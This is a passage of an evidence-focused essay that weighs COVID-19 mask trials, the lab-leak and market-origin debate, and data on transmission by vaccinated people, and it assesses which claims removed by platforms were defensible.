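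Matthews (2021), in *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*, used the trial to argue against requiring masks. Leading scientists had insisted on randomised trials before anyone used hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19, and the trials had found no benefit. He wanted the same standard for masks. His demand for consistency is fair, but a drug with known harms needs stronger evidence than a mask does, and DANMASK-19 did not test the main argument for universal masking, which is that a mask stops an infected wearer from giving the virus to others (source control). The participants in Denmark were surrounded by people without masks, so the trial could measure only how well a mask protected its wearer. The editors of the journal that published the trial thought source control was likely to be the larger benefit, according to the American College of Physicians' *Denmark trial measures effectiveness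 of adding a mask recommendation* (2020).

Researchers at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health ran a similar trial between February and April 2023, when most people had stopped taking precautions. They asked 2,313 adults to wear a surgical mask near other people in public places for two weeks, and 2,262 to go without. In the mask group 8.9 per cent reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, against 12.2 per cent in the control group. *Personal protective effect of wearing surgical face masks in public spaces* (Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues, 2024) gives the difference as 3.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 5.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

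Bias is a more serious worry. The participants knew whether they were wearing masks and reported their own symptoms, so those in the mask group may have been slower to count a sniffle as an illness. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Face masks reduced the risk of respiratory infection* reports that 20.7 per cent of the mask group dropped out, against 13.7 per cent of the control group. The dropouts alone probably do not explain the result. To cancel the difference in infections, about a quarter of those who left the mask group would need to have had symptoms, twice the rate in the control group. This assumes that those who left the control group fell ill as often as those who stayed.

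The trial found no clear effect on COVID-19. The odds of a self-reported case were 7 per cent higher in the mask group, but the confidence interval ran from 42 per cent lower to 98 per cent higher. Few participants took a test, according to BMJ Group's *Wearing a face mask in public spaces cuts risk of common respiratory symptoms*, so the trial was unlikely to detect an effect. The institute nevertheless announced "clear results confirming that face masks have a protective effect against infection", which went beyond the reported symptoms the trial had measured.

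### Does it help to promote masks to a whole community?

Abaluck and colleagues ran the largest trial of masks during the pandemic, and the only one described here that could detect source control. They grouped 600 villages in rural Bangladesh into similar pairs and randomly chose one village from each pair for a campaign that began between November 2020 and January 2021. Staff handed out free surgical masks in 200 villages and free cloth masks in 100. They also reminded people in markets and mosques to wear the masks, and enlisted imams and local leaders.

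Observers in public places saw 42.3 per cent of adults wearing a mask properly in the campaign villages, against 13.3 per cent in the control villages. In the campaign villages, 0.68 per cent of people had both COVID-19 symptoms and antibodies in their blood, against 0.76 per cent in the control villages. After statistical adjustment, the researchers estimated a relative reduction of 9.5 per cent, with a confidence interval of 0.5 to 18.5 per cent, which only just excludes no effect. Only about 40 per cent of the people with symptoms agreed to give blood.

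The type of mask seemed to matter. Surgical masks reduced these infections by 11 per cent overall and by 35 per cent among people aged 60 and over. The best estimate for cloth masks was a 6 per cent reduction, but the interval extended from a 22 per cent reduction to a 10 per cent increase. The trial was less able to detect an effect of cloth masks because it had half as many villages using them as using surgical masks.

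The trial also tested WHO's fear that mask wearers would grow careless. In the campaign villages 29.2 per cent of people kept their distance from others, compared with 24.1 per cent in the control villages. This counts against the fear, but it also makes the main result harder to interpret, because the extra distancing, and not only the masks, could have prevented some of the infections.

*Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial* raises the more damaging objection that field staff knew which villages had the campaign and enrolled significantly more people there. The control villages had 13,853 people with symptoms and the campaign villages 13,307, which is only 4 per cent fewer. The rate of symptoms was 11 per cent lower in the campaign villages largely because the trial counted roughly 13,000 more people there. If the staff enrolled more healthy people in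 those villages, the rate would have been lower even without any effect from masks.

Abaluck and colleagues had noticed part of this imbalance. They found too many people aged 18 to 30 in the campaign villages, possibly because families described teenagers as adults to get more masks, but the results held when they left that age group out. They also found that the two sets of villages had similar levels of illness before the campaign. These checks weaken the objection but don't eliminate it. The trial is moderate evidence that promoting surgical masks reduces illness, but only weak evidence of how much.

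Even if the 9.5 per cent figure is exactly right, it measures the effect of a campaign that persuaded 29 more people in every hundred to wear a mask, so the effect of wearing one must be larger. *Instrumental variables for implementation science* uses the Bangladesh trial to show how to separate the two effects. In its crudest form, the method divides the fall in illness by the rise in mask-wearing, which gives a reduction of about 33 per cent if everyone went from no mask to a mask. The range around that figure is wide, from about 2 to 64 per cent, and the calculation assumes that the campaign reduced illness only by getting more people to wear masks.

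An earlier trial shows how this gap can hide an effect altogether. In *Facemask against viral respiratory infections among Hajj pilgrims*, researchers offered masks to pilgrims in some tents in Mecca but not in others. About 25 per cent of the first group wore a mask daily, but so did 14 per cent of the second. If daily wearing halved the risk of infection, and the many pilgrims who wore masks occasionally got no benefit, the group offered masks would have only about 6 per cent fewer infections. Even with 7,687 participants, the trial could easily have missed a difference of that size.

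### The Cochrane review and how people misread it

Cochrane's full update, *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, appeared in January 2023 and included studies from the pandemic. According to Heneghan and Jefferson (the review's lead author), it drew on 78 randomised trials with more than 610,000 participants. The review also covered measures such as hand-washing, so not all the trials were about masks. It concluded that masks made "little or no difference" to the spread of respiratory viruses.

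Many commentators reported this as proof that masks do not work. Tom Jefferson encouraged them. "There is just no evidence that they make any difference. Full stop," he told Demasi (2024), who repeats the remark in *Does the new study on face masks show they prevent respiratory illnesses?*

In March 2023, Karla Soares-Weiser, editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, said that "masks don't work" was an inaccurate and misleading interpretation of the review (Cochrane, 2023). She explained that the reviewers had examined whether *promoting* masks slows the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive. The trials could not establish whether wearing a mask reduces a person's risk. According to the review's abstract, biased trials and poor adherence prevent firm conclusions, which supports her reading. Cochrane later stopped seeking changes to the abstract and plain-language summary,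 so the wording that commentators had relied on remained.

Soares-Weiser had the better reading, but she was not claiming that masks work. A government deciding whether a mask campaign is worth the money should take the Cochrane result seriously, because governments have to plan for people who ignore the advice. Someone deciding whether to wear a respirator when visiting a sick relative learns little from that result.

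Sceptics also argue from the burden of proof. *Reevaluating Mask Effectiveness*, a review from December 2024, points out that drug regulators rarely approve a treatment without a proper randomised trial, and accept observational studies only when the effects are very large. By this standard nobody has proved either that masks work or that they are useless, so the standard supports treating the question as open.

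### The statements that platforms removed

Meta's list in 2022 included the claim that "wearing a face mask properly does not help prevent the spread of COVID-19". This claim concerns masks that people wear *properly*, so a campaign's failure to get people to wear them does not support it. It also rules out any benefit from masks, including source control. By June 2022 the evidence on filtration, most of the observational studies and the Bangladesh trial all contradicted it. The claim was false as a general statement about masks, although no single trial had settled the matter. Meta would have had a weaker case for banning the claim that *cloth* masks do not help.

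In August 2021, YouTube removed a video by Rand Paul, a Republican senator and eye surgeon, and barred him from uploading for a week. YouTube acted because Paul had said that most masks sold over the counter do not work and do not prevent infection, and that science shows cloth masks do not work.

Whether cloth masks reduce infection was an open question in August 2021. Laboratory tests showed that they filter some particles, but the Bangladesh results had not yet been published and later proved unclear about cloth. The libertarian Cato Institute's *How effective are cloth face masks* argued that there was little consensus behind masking as Americans commonly practised it. In January 2022 the CDC told the public that loosely woven cloth masks protect least and respirators most. Paul was still wrong to say that science had settled the question. His broader statement also covered surgical masks,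 since many are sold over the counter. He was probably wrong to deny that these give any protection, although DANMASK-19 had left room for doubt about whether they protect the wearer. YouTube treated both his overconfident claim about cloth masks and his less defensible broader claim as plainly false.

The deleted video of Florida Governor Ron DeSantis was about masks for children. Martin Kulldorff, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, said that children should not wear masks and did not need them to protect themselves or others. Jay Bhattacharya, a health economist at Stanford, said that masks on children do not help limit the spread of the disease.

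Kulldorff's advice against masks was partly a value judgement, but Bhattacharya's statement was a factual claim that was still unsettled when YouTube removed the video in April 2021. The then-current edition of *Physical Interventions to Interrupt or Reduce the Spread of Respiratory Viruses* included no trial run during the pandemic, and DANMASK-19 had enrolled only adults. The case for masks in schools was based on filtration and on observational studies, which did not justify treating Bhattacharya's claim as false.

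The authorities also disagreed about children. CDC recommended masks from age two, while WHO and UNICEF had advised in August 2020 that children aged five and under should not have to wear them. Kulldorff's position on four-year-olds contradicted CDC's and was close to WHO's.

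## Genetic, market and intelligence evidence: the lab-leak hypothesis

Because no trial can show where the virus came from, researchers have to infer it from where the first known patients lived, how the viral genome compares with others, which animals Wuhan's markets sold, and what a virology institute in the city was doing. Most experts who have given an opinion think the first person infected caught the virus from an animal. But nobody has found the infected animal or shown that a laboratory had the virus before the outbreak.

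### Three claims about a laboratory

People who said the virus "came from a lab" could mean that somebody released it on purpose, that scientists engineered it, or that it escaped by accident. An accident requires no engineering, since a researcher could have caught a natural virus while collecting bat samples or handling them later. The virus could also have changed in the laboratory without anyone editing its genes, because researchers often grow viruses for many generations in cells or animals, and the viruses mutate as they multiply.

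Deliberate release has very little support. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Covid Origins* (2024), forecasters with strong track records gave a probability of only 1 per cent to a leftover category that included it. US intelligence agencies agreed in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon. Most also thought genetic engineering unlikely, but with low confidence, and two said there was too little evidence to judge.

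In 2021 WHO set up an advisory group of outside scientists to study the virus's origins. Its report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), found no scientific evidence favouring deliberate manipulation over natural mutation and recombination, in which viruses swap stretches of their genomes. The group considered a laboratory accident separately and said it could neither prove nor rule out that possibility.

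### What Facebook banned and then allowed

On 8 February 2021 Facebook began deleting claims that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". That wording covered an engineered virus, whether its release was deliberate or accidental, but not an accident involving a natural virus. It is unclear whether it covered a virus that had changed while researchers were growing it.

News organisations described the rule more broadly. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) said Facebook had banned posts suggesting that the virus emerged from a laboratory. A reader would have thought the whole lab-leak hypothesis was forbidden. As Rosen explained, even posts outside the rule could lose much of their audience if fact-checkers rated them false.

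Facebook explained the ban by citing its consultations with WHO and other health organisations. In a statement reproduced in Brief19's *Special Briefing* (2021), it also called the man-made claim a common hoax that several of its fact-checking partners had debunked. Neither explanation shows how a claim about the virus's origin could cause imminent physical harm, which was Meta's usual condition for deleting health claims. Facebook acted only five days after a WHO team visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses, and the team's report did not appear until March.

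When Facebook withdrew the ban on 26 May, it cited no new evidence that people had made the virus. According to The Times of Israel's *Facebook reverses ban on posts claiming COVID-19 was lab-made*, the Biden administration had for months played down the idea of a laboratory origin as a fringe theory before the president ordered his inquiry.

Facebook's reversal let users say again that the virus was engineered. That claim had less support than the suggestion of a lab accident with a natural virus, which the published wording of Facebook's rule had never prohibited.

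Treating a question as open means that the evidence does not justify a firm answer, not that the disputed claim is true or has a 50% probability. Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, suggested in the Times of Israel article that the best current answer is sometimes "it's possible, but experts think it's unlikely". In February 2021, that would have been a fair answer to the question of whether the virus was engineered, and it is still a fair answer now.

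### How scientists came to agree in public

On 19 February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in the medical journal *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". The letter did not distinguish between a bioweapon and a laboratory accident. Peter Daszak, who organised it, was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had passed US research money to the Wuhan institute. The signatories declared no competing interests, and *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure from Daszak only in June 2021. Readers needed to know about his interest to decide how much weight to give his assurance, though it does not make the letter wrong.

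In March 2020 five scientists published "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" in the journal *Nature Medicine*. They compared the virus's genome with those of related coronaviruses and concluded that nobody had purposefully manipulated it. They also wrote that they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible. Comparing genomes can provide evidence about engineering, but it could not rule out an accident in which a natural virus infected a laboratory worker, because that virus would have a natural genome. They conceded that nobody could yet prove or disprove the other theories of the virus's origin.

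Its lead author, Kristian Andersen, had told his co-authors at the beginning of February that a laboratory escape was "so friggin' likely", according to Hart's *Nobody Needed a Bribe*, an article in a newsletter that favours the lab-leak hypothesis. Andersen later told Congress that he changed his mind as he saw more evidence, including pangolin coronaviruses that attached to cells in a similar way. Four of the paper's five authors still defended an animal origin in *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic* (Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues, 2025). But people who read the original paper in 2020 could not have known how recently Andersen had thought a laboratory escape likely.

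Officials and journalists made the conclusion sound even firmer. Racket News' *The Covid Cover-Up Suffers a Blow in Court* quotes Francis Collins, then head of the US National Institutes of Health, saying the study left "little room to refute a natural origin". ABC News ran a headline telling conspiracy theorists they were wrong. Yet by 27 March, ten days after the paper came out, US defence intelligence analysts were considering a laboratory scenario. About three months later, scientists at the same agency judged it plausible that an engineered virus had escaped from the Wuhan institute, according to *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that sues for government records.

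The Trump White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025) accuses Anthony Fauci of prompting the "Proximal origin" paper to promote a natural origin. Fauci did convene a call with its future authors on 1 February 2020, which shows that he was interested in the question but not that he chose their conclusion.

In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that an accidental release and a natural origin both remained viable, and asked for a proper investigation. The WHO team that visited Wuhan had called a laboratory origin very unlikely, but critics said it had received too little data to conclude this. Signers of the letter did not have to favor the lab-leak hypothesis, and one of them, the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey, later led one of the main studies pointing to a market origin.

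The lab-leak hypothesis therefore changed status mainly because some scientists and officials had overstated the evidence against it. The published case against the virus having been engineered was fairly good in March 2020, but people also used it to dismiss a lab accident.

### The case for the market

The Huanan market in Wuhan sold seafood and live wild animals. Officials in Wuhan identified 174 people who fell ill with COVID-19 in 2019. Among those whose history they knew, 32.8 per cent had a link to Huanan, 22.6 per cent had a link to another market, and 44.6 per cent had no known contact with any market. Worobey and colleagues mapped where the patients lived and found that more of them lived close to Huanan than expected, even among those with no known link to it.

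Some of the clustering of early cases around the Huanan market may reflect where doctors looked. Under the first official definition, a patient with a link to the market could count as a suspected case by meeting fewer medical criteria than other patients. That would inflate the number of linked cases. It doesn't explain as well why the unlinked patients also lived nearby, although local hospitals may have searched harder or kept better records. An infected person could also have brought the virus to the crowded market, where it spread. The WHO advisers accepted that the market mattered in the early spread but did not conclude that the first infection happened there.

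Genetic evidence may point to more than one animal-to-human infection. The earliest known viruses fall into two slightly different groups, lineages A and B. Pekar and colleagues estimated that lineage B entered people around 18 November 2019 (range 23 October to 8 December) and that lineage A entered separately days or weeks later. They called a single introduction "highly unlikely". Because most introductions die out without starting an epidemic, it might have taken about eight (range 2 to 25) to produce two surviving lineages. Several introductions seem more likely to have come from a group of infected animals than from a laboratory.

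The argument for two introductions depends on a model and a small number of early genomes. One lineage could have evolved from the other in untested people. WHO has asked a Chinese data centre for 508 viral sequences from patients in January and February 2020, but the centre has not released them. The White House, however, overstates the case for a single introduction by presenting it as a finding from the data, although Pekar and colleagues concluded the opposite.

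Physical evidence also comes from the market, where traders had sold raccoon dogs, mink and civets, all of which can catch the virus. Starting on 1 January 2020, Chinese investigators swabbed surfaces, cages and drains there, and 73 of the swabs contained the virus. Crits-Christoph and colleagues reanalysed the genetic data and found raccoon dog DNA at the wildlife stalls. Some of the samples with animal DNA also contained large amounts of viral material. Susceptible animals had therefore been in the same places as the virus, but by January infected people had been there too, so the animals were not necessarily infected.

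The weakest point in the case for an animal origin is that no infected source animal has been found. Investigators tested 457 animals in and around the market and found no infection, but WHO's advisers do not list raccoon dogs among the species tested. In the earlier SARS outbreak, investigators tested animals at a market in Guangdong while they were still there, and 14 of 18 were positive. A later survey of game animals in China found no related virus, but it included only 95 raccoon dogs, and most of the animals came from the wild rather than farms. Even if those 95 had been a random sample of farmed raccoon dogs, the result would be compatible with an infection rate of up to 3 per cent.

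The White House argues that evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now. That argument would be strong if investigators had tested the farms that supplied the Huanan market before traders disposed of their animals. WHO's advisers have asked for such tests since 2022 and have received no results.

### The case for the institute

The pandemic began in Wuhan, which has one of the world's leading centres for research on bat coronaviruses. The closest known relatives of the virus came from bats in Laos and Yunnan, in south-west China, far from the city. Scientists who collected samples in such places could have carried a virus to Wuhan, but so could traders, since the Huanan market's suppliers included wildlife farms in Yunnan. The location raises the probability of a laboratory accident without making a natural origin surprising.

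The institute had held a sample of one close relative, RaTG13, since about 2013. Its genome is 96.1 per cent identical to that of SARS-CoV-2, which still leaves differences at well over 1,000 of about 30,000 letters. WHO's advisers consider RaTG13 and the Laotian viruses too distant to have been the direct source. A US intelligence memo of October 2023, quoted in Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, said that evidence that a Chinese laboratory held the virus or a closely related one would significantly support a laboratory origin. Nobody has published such evidence.

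Much of the argument over whether the virus was engineered concerns its furin cleavage site, the point where furin, an enzyme in human cells, can cut the spike protein. The cut helps the virus enter cells. The site comes from 12 extra genetic letters that none of the virus's known close relatives have. Supporters of the engineering claim think somebody inserted them. Defenders of a natural origin reply that more distant coronaviruses have similar sites, including the MERS virus and two that cause colds, and that coronaviruses often acquire new stretches of genome by recombination.

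According to the White House page, the virus has a biological characteristic "not found in nature". If this refers to the furin site, it is wrong, because the site is unusual only within the virus's own branch of the coronavirus family. The site's presence also can't cleanly distinguish natural viruses from those that passed through a laboratory. The MERS virus acquired a similar site when researchers passed the virus repeatedly through mice, without inserting one.

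In 2018 EcoHealth Alliance, with the Wuhan institute as a partner, asked a US defence research agency to fund DEFUSE, a project that included plans to engineer human-specific cleavage sites into bat coronaviruses. The agency declined, and nobody has shown that the partners did this work anyway. The proposal became public in September 2021, so Facebook could not have considered it that February. The proposal shows that scientists close to the institute had thought of an experiment that could have produced a virus with this feature, which strengthens the case for investigating the institute's records.

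The White House also says that researchers at the institute had COVID-like symptoms in the autumn of 2019. US intelligence agencies reported in June 2023 that some staff had been ill, but that other diseases could have caused their symptoms. Chinese scientists tested blood that 32,484 people had donated before 2020 and found no antibodies to the virus. If the donors were typical and the tests missed nobody, at most about 1 person in 11,000 had been infected, or roughly 1,000 people in a city of 11 million. This is good evidence against a large hidden outbreak, but it does not rule out a few infections among laboratory workers.

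Outsiders cannot check much more, because China refused WHO's requests for laboratory staff health records, safety audits and research documents. The WHO team in 2021 received verbal assurances about safety but made no physical inspection. Outsiders have also waited years for wildlife-farm tests and early viral sequences, which might support an animal origin. Chinese law bans the wildlife trade in such markets, so officials could have reasons to hide evidence about either explanation, and the refusal is not necessarily a sign of guilt.

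### Confidence and disagreement in the assessments

The US agencies' latest known views come from a memo dated 17 January 2025 by the National Intelligence Council, which brings the agencies' analysis together. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) released a heavily redacted copy in June 2026, and Hart quotes a later version with fewer redactions. The table compares these views with three others. One comes from *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024), which reports the only large international survey to measure expert opinion directly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, published the report.

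| Body | Date | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 2021 | Research-related incident | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy | 2023 | Research-related incident | Low |
| CIA | January 2025 | Research-related incident | Low |
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed US agencies | 2021, still held in January 2025 | Contact with an infected animal | Low in 2021 |
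| BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service | 2020, reported in March 2025 | Laboratory accident | 80 to 95 per cent |
| WHO's advisory group | June 2025 | Animal | Best supported, but inconclusive |
| 168 experts surveyed | February 2024 | Animal | Median 90 per cent, mean 77 per cent |

The CIA's statement, quoted by CBS News, said that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one and that both remained plausible. The CIA gave no probability. It held this view with "low confidence", which suggests that the evidence is deficient, inconclusive or contradictory (Taipei Times, 2025).

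The CIA had no new intelligence. The Biden administration had asked for the review, and John Ratcliffe, Trump's new CIA director, ordered its release two days after taking office. Ratcliffe had already said publicly that he believed the virus leaked from the Wuhan institute, so he had an interest in publishing the review. But the judgement was not his, since it appears in the memo of 17 January, written before Trump took office.

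Every agency that has publicly changed its view has moved towards a laboratory, as Hart points out, but the CIA and the Department of Energy had previously been undecided. The same number of agencies favoured an animal origin in January 2025 as in 2021. The Department of Energy said in 2023 that it could not collect intelligence on the question itself and relied on the other agencies, so three agencies leaning towards a laboratory are weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, two agencies had changed their confidence levels because of new reporting, but ODNI blacked out their names and the reasons.

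The German estimate is much more confident than any of the American ones, and outsiders know it only from the newspapers *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. WHO asked Germany for the underlying material, but the German government replied that its report was still in preparation, so WHO's advisers could not assess the evidence. Without that evidence, there is little reason to prefer the German figure to the American ones.

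WHO's advisers did not all agree either. Four members asked to keep their names off the report, and one of them also resigned. One of the listed authors objected to considering a laboratory incident at all. Critics quoted by IPS (2025) said the report added almost nothing to earlier independent work. In February 2026, 23 of the group's 27 original members repeated in a *Nature* comment, *COVID's origins*, that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

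The balance of peer-reviewed evidence depends partly on what China has released, because scientists can publish papers on genomes and market swabs but not on safety records they have never seen. This is a reason to hold the natural-origin view with less confidence, but it is not positive evidence of an accident.

Ackerman and colleagues invited 1,138 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists to take a survey on the origin of COVID-19, and used answers from 168 of them in 47 countries. Four in five thought a natural origin more likely than not, while one in five put the chance of a different origin at 50 per cent or more. On average, respondents gave a research-related accident a probability of 21 per cent. Twelve per cent thought no further research was needed, and 51 per cent said major gaps remained.

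These figures show broad agreement that an animal origin is more likely, but not that the accident theory is debunked, since few people would give a one-in-five chance to something they considered debunked. Virologists' and epidemiologists' views did not differ significantly, which is some evidence against the suspicion that virologists were merely protecting their field.

The survey has serious weaknesses. Only 15 per cent of those invited completed it, and people with strong opinions may have been more willing to answer. The researchers excluded countries that are not politically free, including China, to protect participants from pressure. Enserink (2024) reports in *Virologists and epidemiologists back natural origin for COVID-19, survey suggests* that 78 per cent of respondents did not know about the DEFUSE proposal, and a third claimed to know a paper that did not exist. Ackerman and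 colleagues found that familiarity with the literature made no significant difference to respondents' views, but respondents had reported their own familiarity, so this result is not very reassuring.

The dispute became more political in 2026, but no decisive evidence emerged. In May, CIA officer Jim Erdman testified to a Senate committee that managers had rewritten an analysis favouring a laboratory origin so that it reached no conclusion, The Debrief reported. He had also said that six of seven technical experts favoured a laboratory origin. If he is right, the CIA's earlier indecision understated its specialists' confidence, but those specialists could still have been wrong.

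On 18 June Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, released more documents and accused Fauci of lying to Congress about his dealings with intelligence officials. Fauci had called earlier accusations of a cover-up "preposterous". He has said that a lab leak and a natural origin both remain plausible, but that the evidence leans towards a natural origin. Çebi Demir (2026) noted in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that nobody had independently verified the documents.

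By 2026 American officials were overstating the case against a natural origin, after their predecessors had overstated the case for one in 2020. Gabbard's office titled its announcement *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. The title treats a laboratory origin as established, though two days earlier the same office had released the memo in which the intelligence agencies called both explanations plausible. The White House also now presents a laboratory leak as the virus's true origin.

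## Infection data: do vaccinated people transmit the virus?

The first COVID-19 vaccine trials, in 2020, mainly counted participants who fell ill and then tested positive. This was a quick way to learn whether the vaccines prevented disease. But the trials missed many people who caught the virus without symptoms, and they did not track whether participants infected their families and colleagues. When vaccination began that December, nobody could tell from the trial results how much it would slow the spread of the virus.

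### How protection against infection affects transmission

A vaccine can lower a person's chance of catching a virus, make them less infectious if they catch it, and protect them from severe disease. *Viral Load in COVID-19 Patients* explains that the COVID-19 vaccines are effective but do not give sterilising immunity, which is complete protection against infection. Some vaccinated people therefore catch and shed the virus, even if the vaccine keeps nearly all of them out of hospital.

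A vaccine's effect on transmission depends on how many vaccinated people catch the virus and how infectious they are when they do. Suppose 100 people in an unvaccinated group catch the virus and each infects one other person. In a similar vaccinated group, the vaccine halves the number of infections and makes each infected person 40 per cent less infectious. The 50 people who still catch the virus then infect 30 others instead of 100, so the vaccine has cut transmission by 70 per cent. In general, if a vaccine prevents a fraction *a* of infections and reduces infectiousness by a fraction *b*, it cuts transmission by 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

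Even if the vaccine in this example had no effect on infectiousness, it would still halve transmission. A study that finds vaccinated and unvaccinated patients equally infectious therefore doesn't show that vaccination has no effect on transmission, because the study leaves out everyone who avoided infection.

### The CDC director's statement of March 2021

On 29 March 2021 Rochelle Walensky, then director of the CDC, told MSNBC that the agency's data suggested "vaccinated people do not carry the virus, don't get sick". She was citing a CDC study published that day. The blog post *CDC reverses Walensky statement that vaccinated are no longer contagious* (Awesome Capital, 2021) reports that the study found that people who had received both doses of the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine were 90 per cent less likely to be infected.

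If that figure was right, vaccinated people would spread the virus far less than others, even if those who caught it were as infectious as anyone else. But one in ten of the expected infections would still happen. Fortune's *Scientists protest CDC director's upbeat vaccine comments* (2021) quotes the vaccine researcher Paul Duprex in response: "Don't think for one second that they cannot get infected."

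According to KION, a Californian television station, a CDC spokesperson qualified her remarks three days after the interview. The spokesperson said that some fully vaccinated people could get COVID-19 and that "the evidence isn't clear whether they can spread the virus to others", according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC walks back director's claim that vaccinated people don't carry COVID-19* (2021). This correction was accurate about vaccinated people who had caught the virus, since researchers knew little about how infectious they were. But it gave too pessimistic an impression of vaccination overall, because a vaccine that prevents nine in ten infections almost certainly reduces transmission.

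Walensky's version had already spread. On 1 April, a Fortune newsletter by Morris and Mukherjee (2021), *It's official*, stated in its headline that vaccinated people don't transmit COVID-19. The next day, the magazine added a note that scientists disputed this.

In May the CDC advised that fully vaccinated people could go without masks in most circumstances. KION reported at the time that experts described transmission by vaccinated people as incredibly rare but not impossible. That was a fair summary of the evidence on the variants circulating until then, including Alpha. *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 during indoor clubbing events* cites data from the United States, Britain, Israel and Qatar showing that the vaccines prevented more than 90 per cent of infections with these variants.

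### The Provincetown outbreak

The Delta variant, which spread more easily than earlier variants, became dominant in the United States that summer. In July, thousands of tourists crowded into bars and rented houses in Provincetown, a town in Barnstable County, Massachusetts. In *Outbreak of SARS-CoV-2 Infections, Including COVID-19 Vaccine Breakthrough Infections*, Brown, Vostok and colleagues (2021) identified 469 cases among Massachusetts residents who had been there, of which 346 (74 per cent) were in fully vaccinated people.

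The 74 per cent figure depends on what share of the people exposed were vaccinated. If everyone in town had been vaccinated, every case would have been in a vaccinated person, however well the vaccine worked. Many people overlooked this base rate and took the figure to mean that the vaccines had failed.

Sixty-nine per cent of eligible Massachusetts residents were vaccinated. If the same was true of the people at the gatherings, vaccinated people were about 26 per cent more likely than the others to become a known case, but if 90 per cent of those present were vaccinated, they were about 69 per cent less likely. Brown and colleagues did not know the true share. The events were marketed to adult men, and the crowd may have differed from the state's population in other ways too. They warned that their data were insufficient to draw conclusions about how well the vaccines worked.

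The report also compared how much virus patients carried. A PCR test copies the virus's genetic material in repeated cycles until there is enough to detect, so a sample that needs fewer cycles probably contained more virus. The median was not significantly different between vaccinated patients (22.77 cycles) and the others (21.54). Brown and colleagues wrote that this "might mean" the two groups had similar viral loads, but they called the measure crude and said laboratory studies would have to confirm it.

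Walensky was less careful when the report came out on 30 July. In *Statement from CDC Director Rochelle P. Walensky, MD, MPH on Today's MMWR* (2021), she said the data demonstrated that Delta produced similarly high viral loads in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. This overstated the evidence that infected people were equally infectious whether or not they had been vaccinated. In March she had overstated how much vaccination reduced transmission.

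The CDC had already changed its advice on 27 July, recommending that vaccinated people wear masks indoors in public wherever the virus was spreading widely. This was a reasonable precaution, and it did not mean that the agency thought vaccination had stopped working. Walensky estimated that vaccination still made a symptomatic Delta infection seven times less likely, and hospitalisation or death 20 times less likely, according to Snopes' *Did CDC Say That COVID-19 Vaccines Are 'Failing'?*

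Siddle, Krasilnikova and colleagues later used viral genomes to confirm that vaccinated people had passed on the virus (*Transmission from vaccinated individuals in a large SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant outbreak*, 2022). *Multistate Outbreak of SARS-CoV-2 Infections, Including Vaccine Breakthrough Infections* reported 1,098 cases among people who had been in Provincetown and 30 among close contacts who had not been there. The count of 30 is a minimum because contact tracers rarely find everyone, and it includes people infected by unvaccinated visitors.

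### Household and contact studies

Researchers measure infectiousness by tracking the contacts of an infected person (the index case). The share of contacts who become infected is called the secondary attack rate. Comparing this rate between vaccinated and unvaccinated index cases shows how vaccination affects infectiousness, while comparing it between vaccinated and unvaccinated contacts shows how well vaccination protects against infection.

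Anika Singanayagam and colleagues studied Delta transmission in Britain, with 162 index cases and 231 contacts. *Transmission and Infectious SARS-CoV-2 Shedding Kinetics in Vaccinated and Unvaccinated Individuals* reported that 25 per cent of household contacts exposed to vaccinated index cases caught the virus, compared with 23 per cent of those exposed to unvaccinated ones. It also reported that 25 per cent of vaccinated household contacts became infected, compared with 38 per cent of unvaccinated ones. Vaccination had therefore prevented about a third of infections even among people living with a patient, yet many people cited the first result as proof that it made no difference to transmission.

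Other studies found that vaccination also made people with Delta less infectious. A Dutch analysis of contact-tracing data from August and September 2021, *Vaccine effectiveness against SARS-CoV-2 transmission to household contacts*, estimated that vaccinated index cases were 63 per cent less likely to infect an unvaccinated household member. If the household member was also vaccinated, the reduction was 40 per cent, in addition to the protection from that person's own vaccination. Both confidence intervals, 46 to 75 per cent and 20 to 54 per cent, exclude zero.

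The hospital study that reported Singanayagam's figures may explain how this fits with the Provincetown test results. Vaccinated and other patients had similar viral loads at diagnosis, but the vaccinated stopped shedding live virus sooner. In the Delta period, the rate of onward transmission was 7 per cent (3 of 43) from fully vaccinated patients and 25 per cent (7 of 28) from the others. These numbers are small, but vaccination could plausibly reduce transmission by shortening the infectious period, without changing the result of a first test.

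*Differences in Transmission between SARS-CoV-2 Alpha (B.1.1.7) and Delta (B.1.617.2) Variants* measured both effects in adults' close contacts. The table shows their product, which is an estimate of the total effect on transmission.

| Variant | Vaccinated contact's risk of infection, relative to an unvaccinated contact | Vaccinated case's risk of infecting a contact, relative to an unvaccinated case | Estimated cut in transmission |
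|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.38 | 1.05 (range 0.69 to 1.61) | 60 per cent |
| Delta | 0.37 | 0.61 (range 0.49 to 0.75) | 77 per cent |

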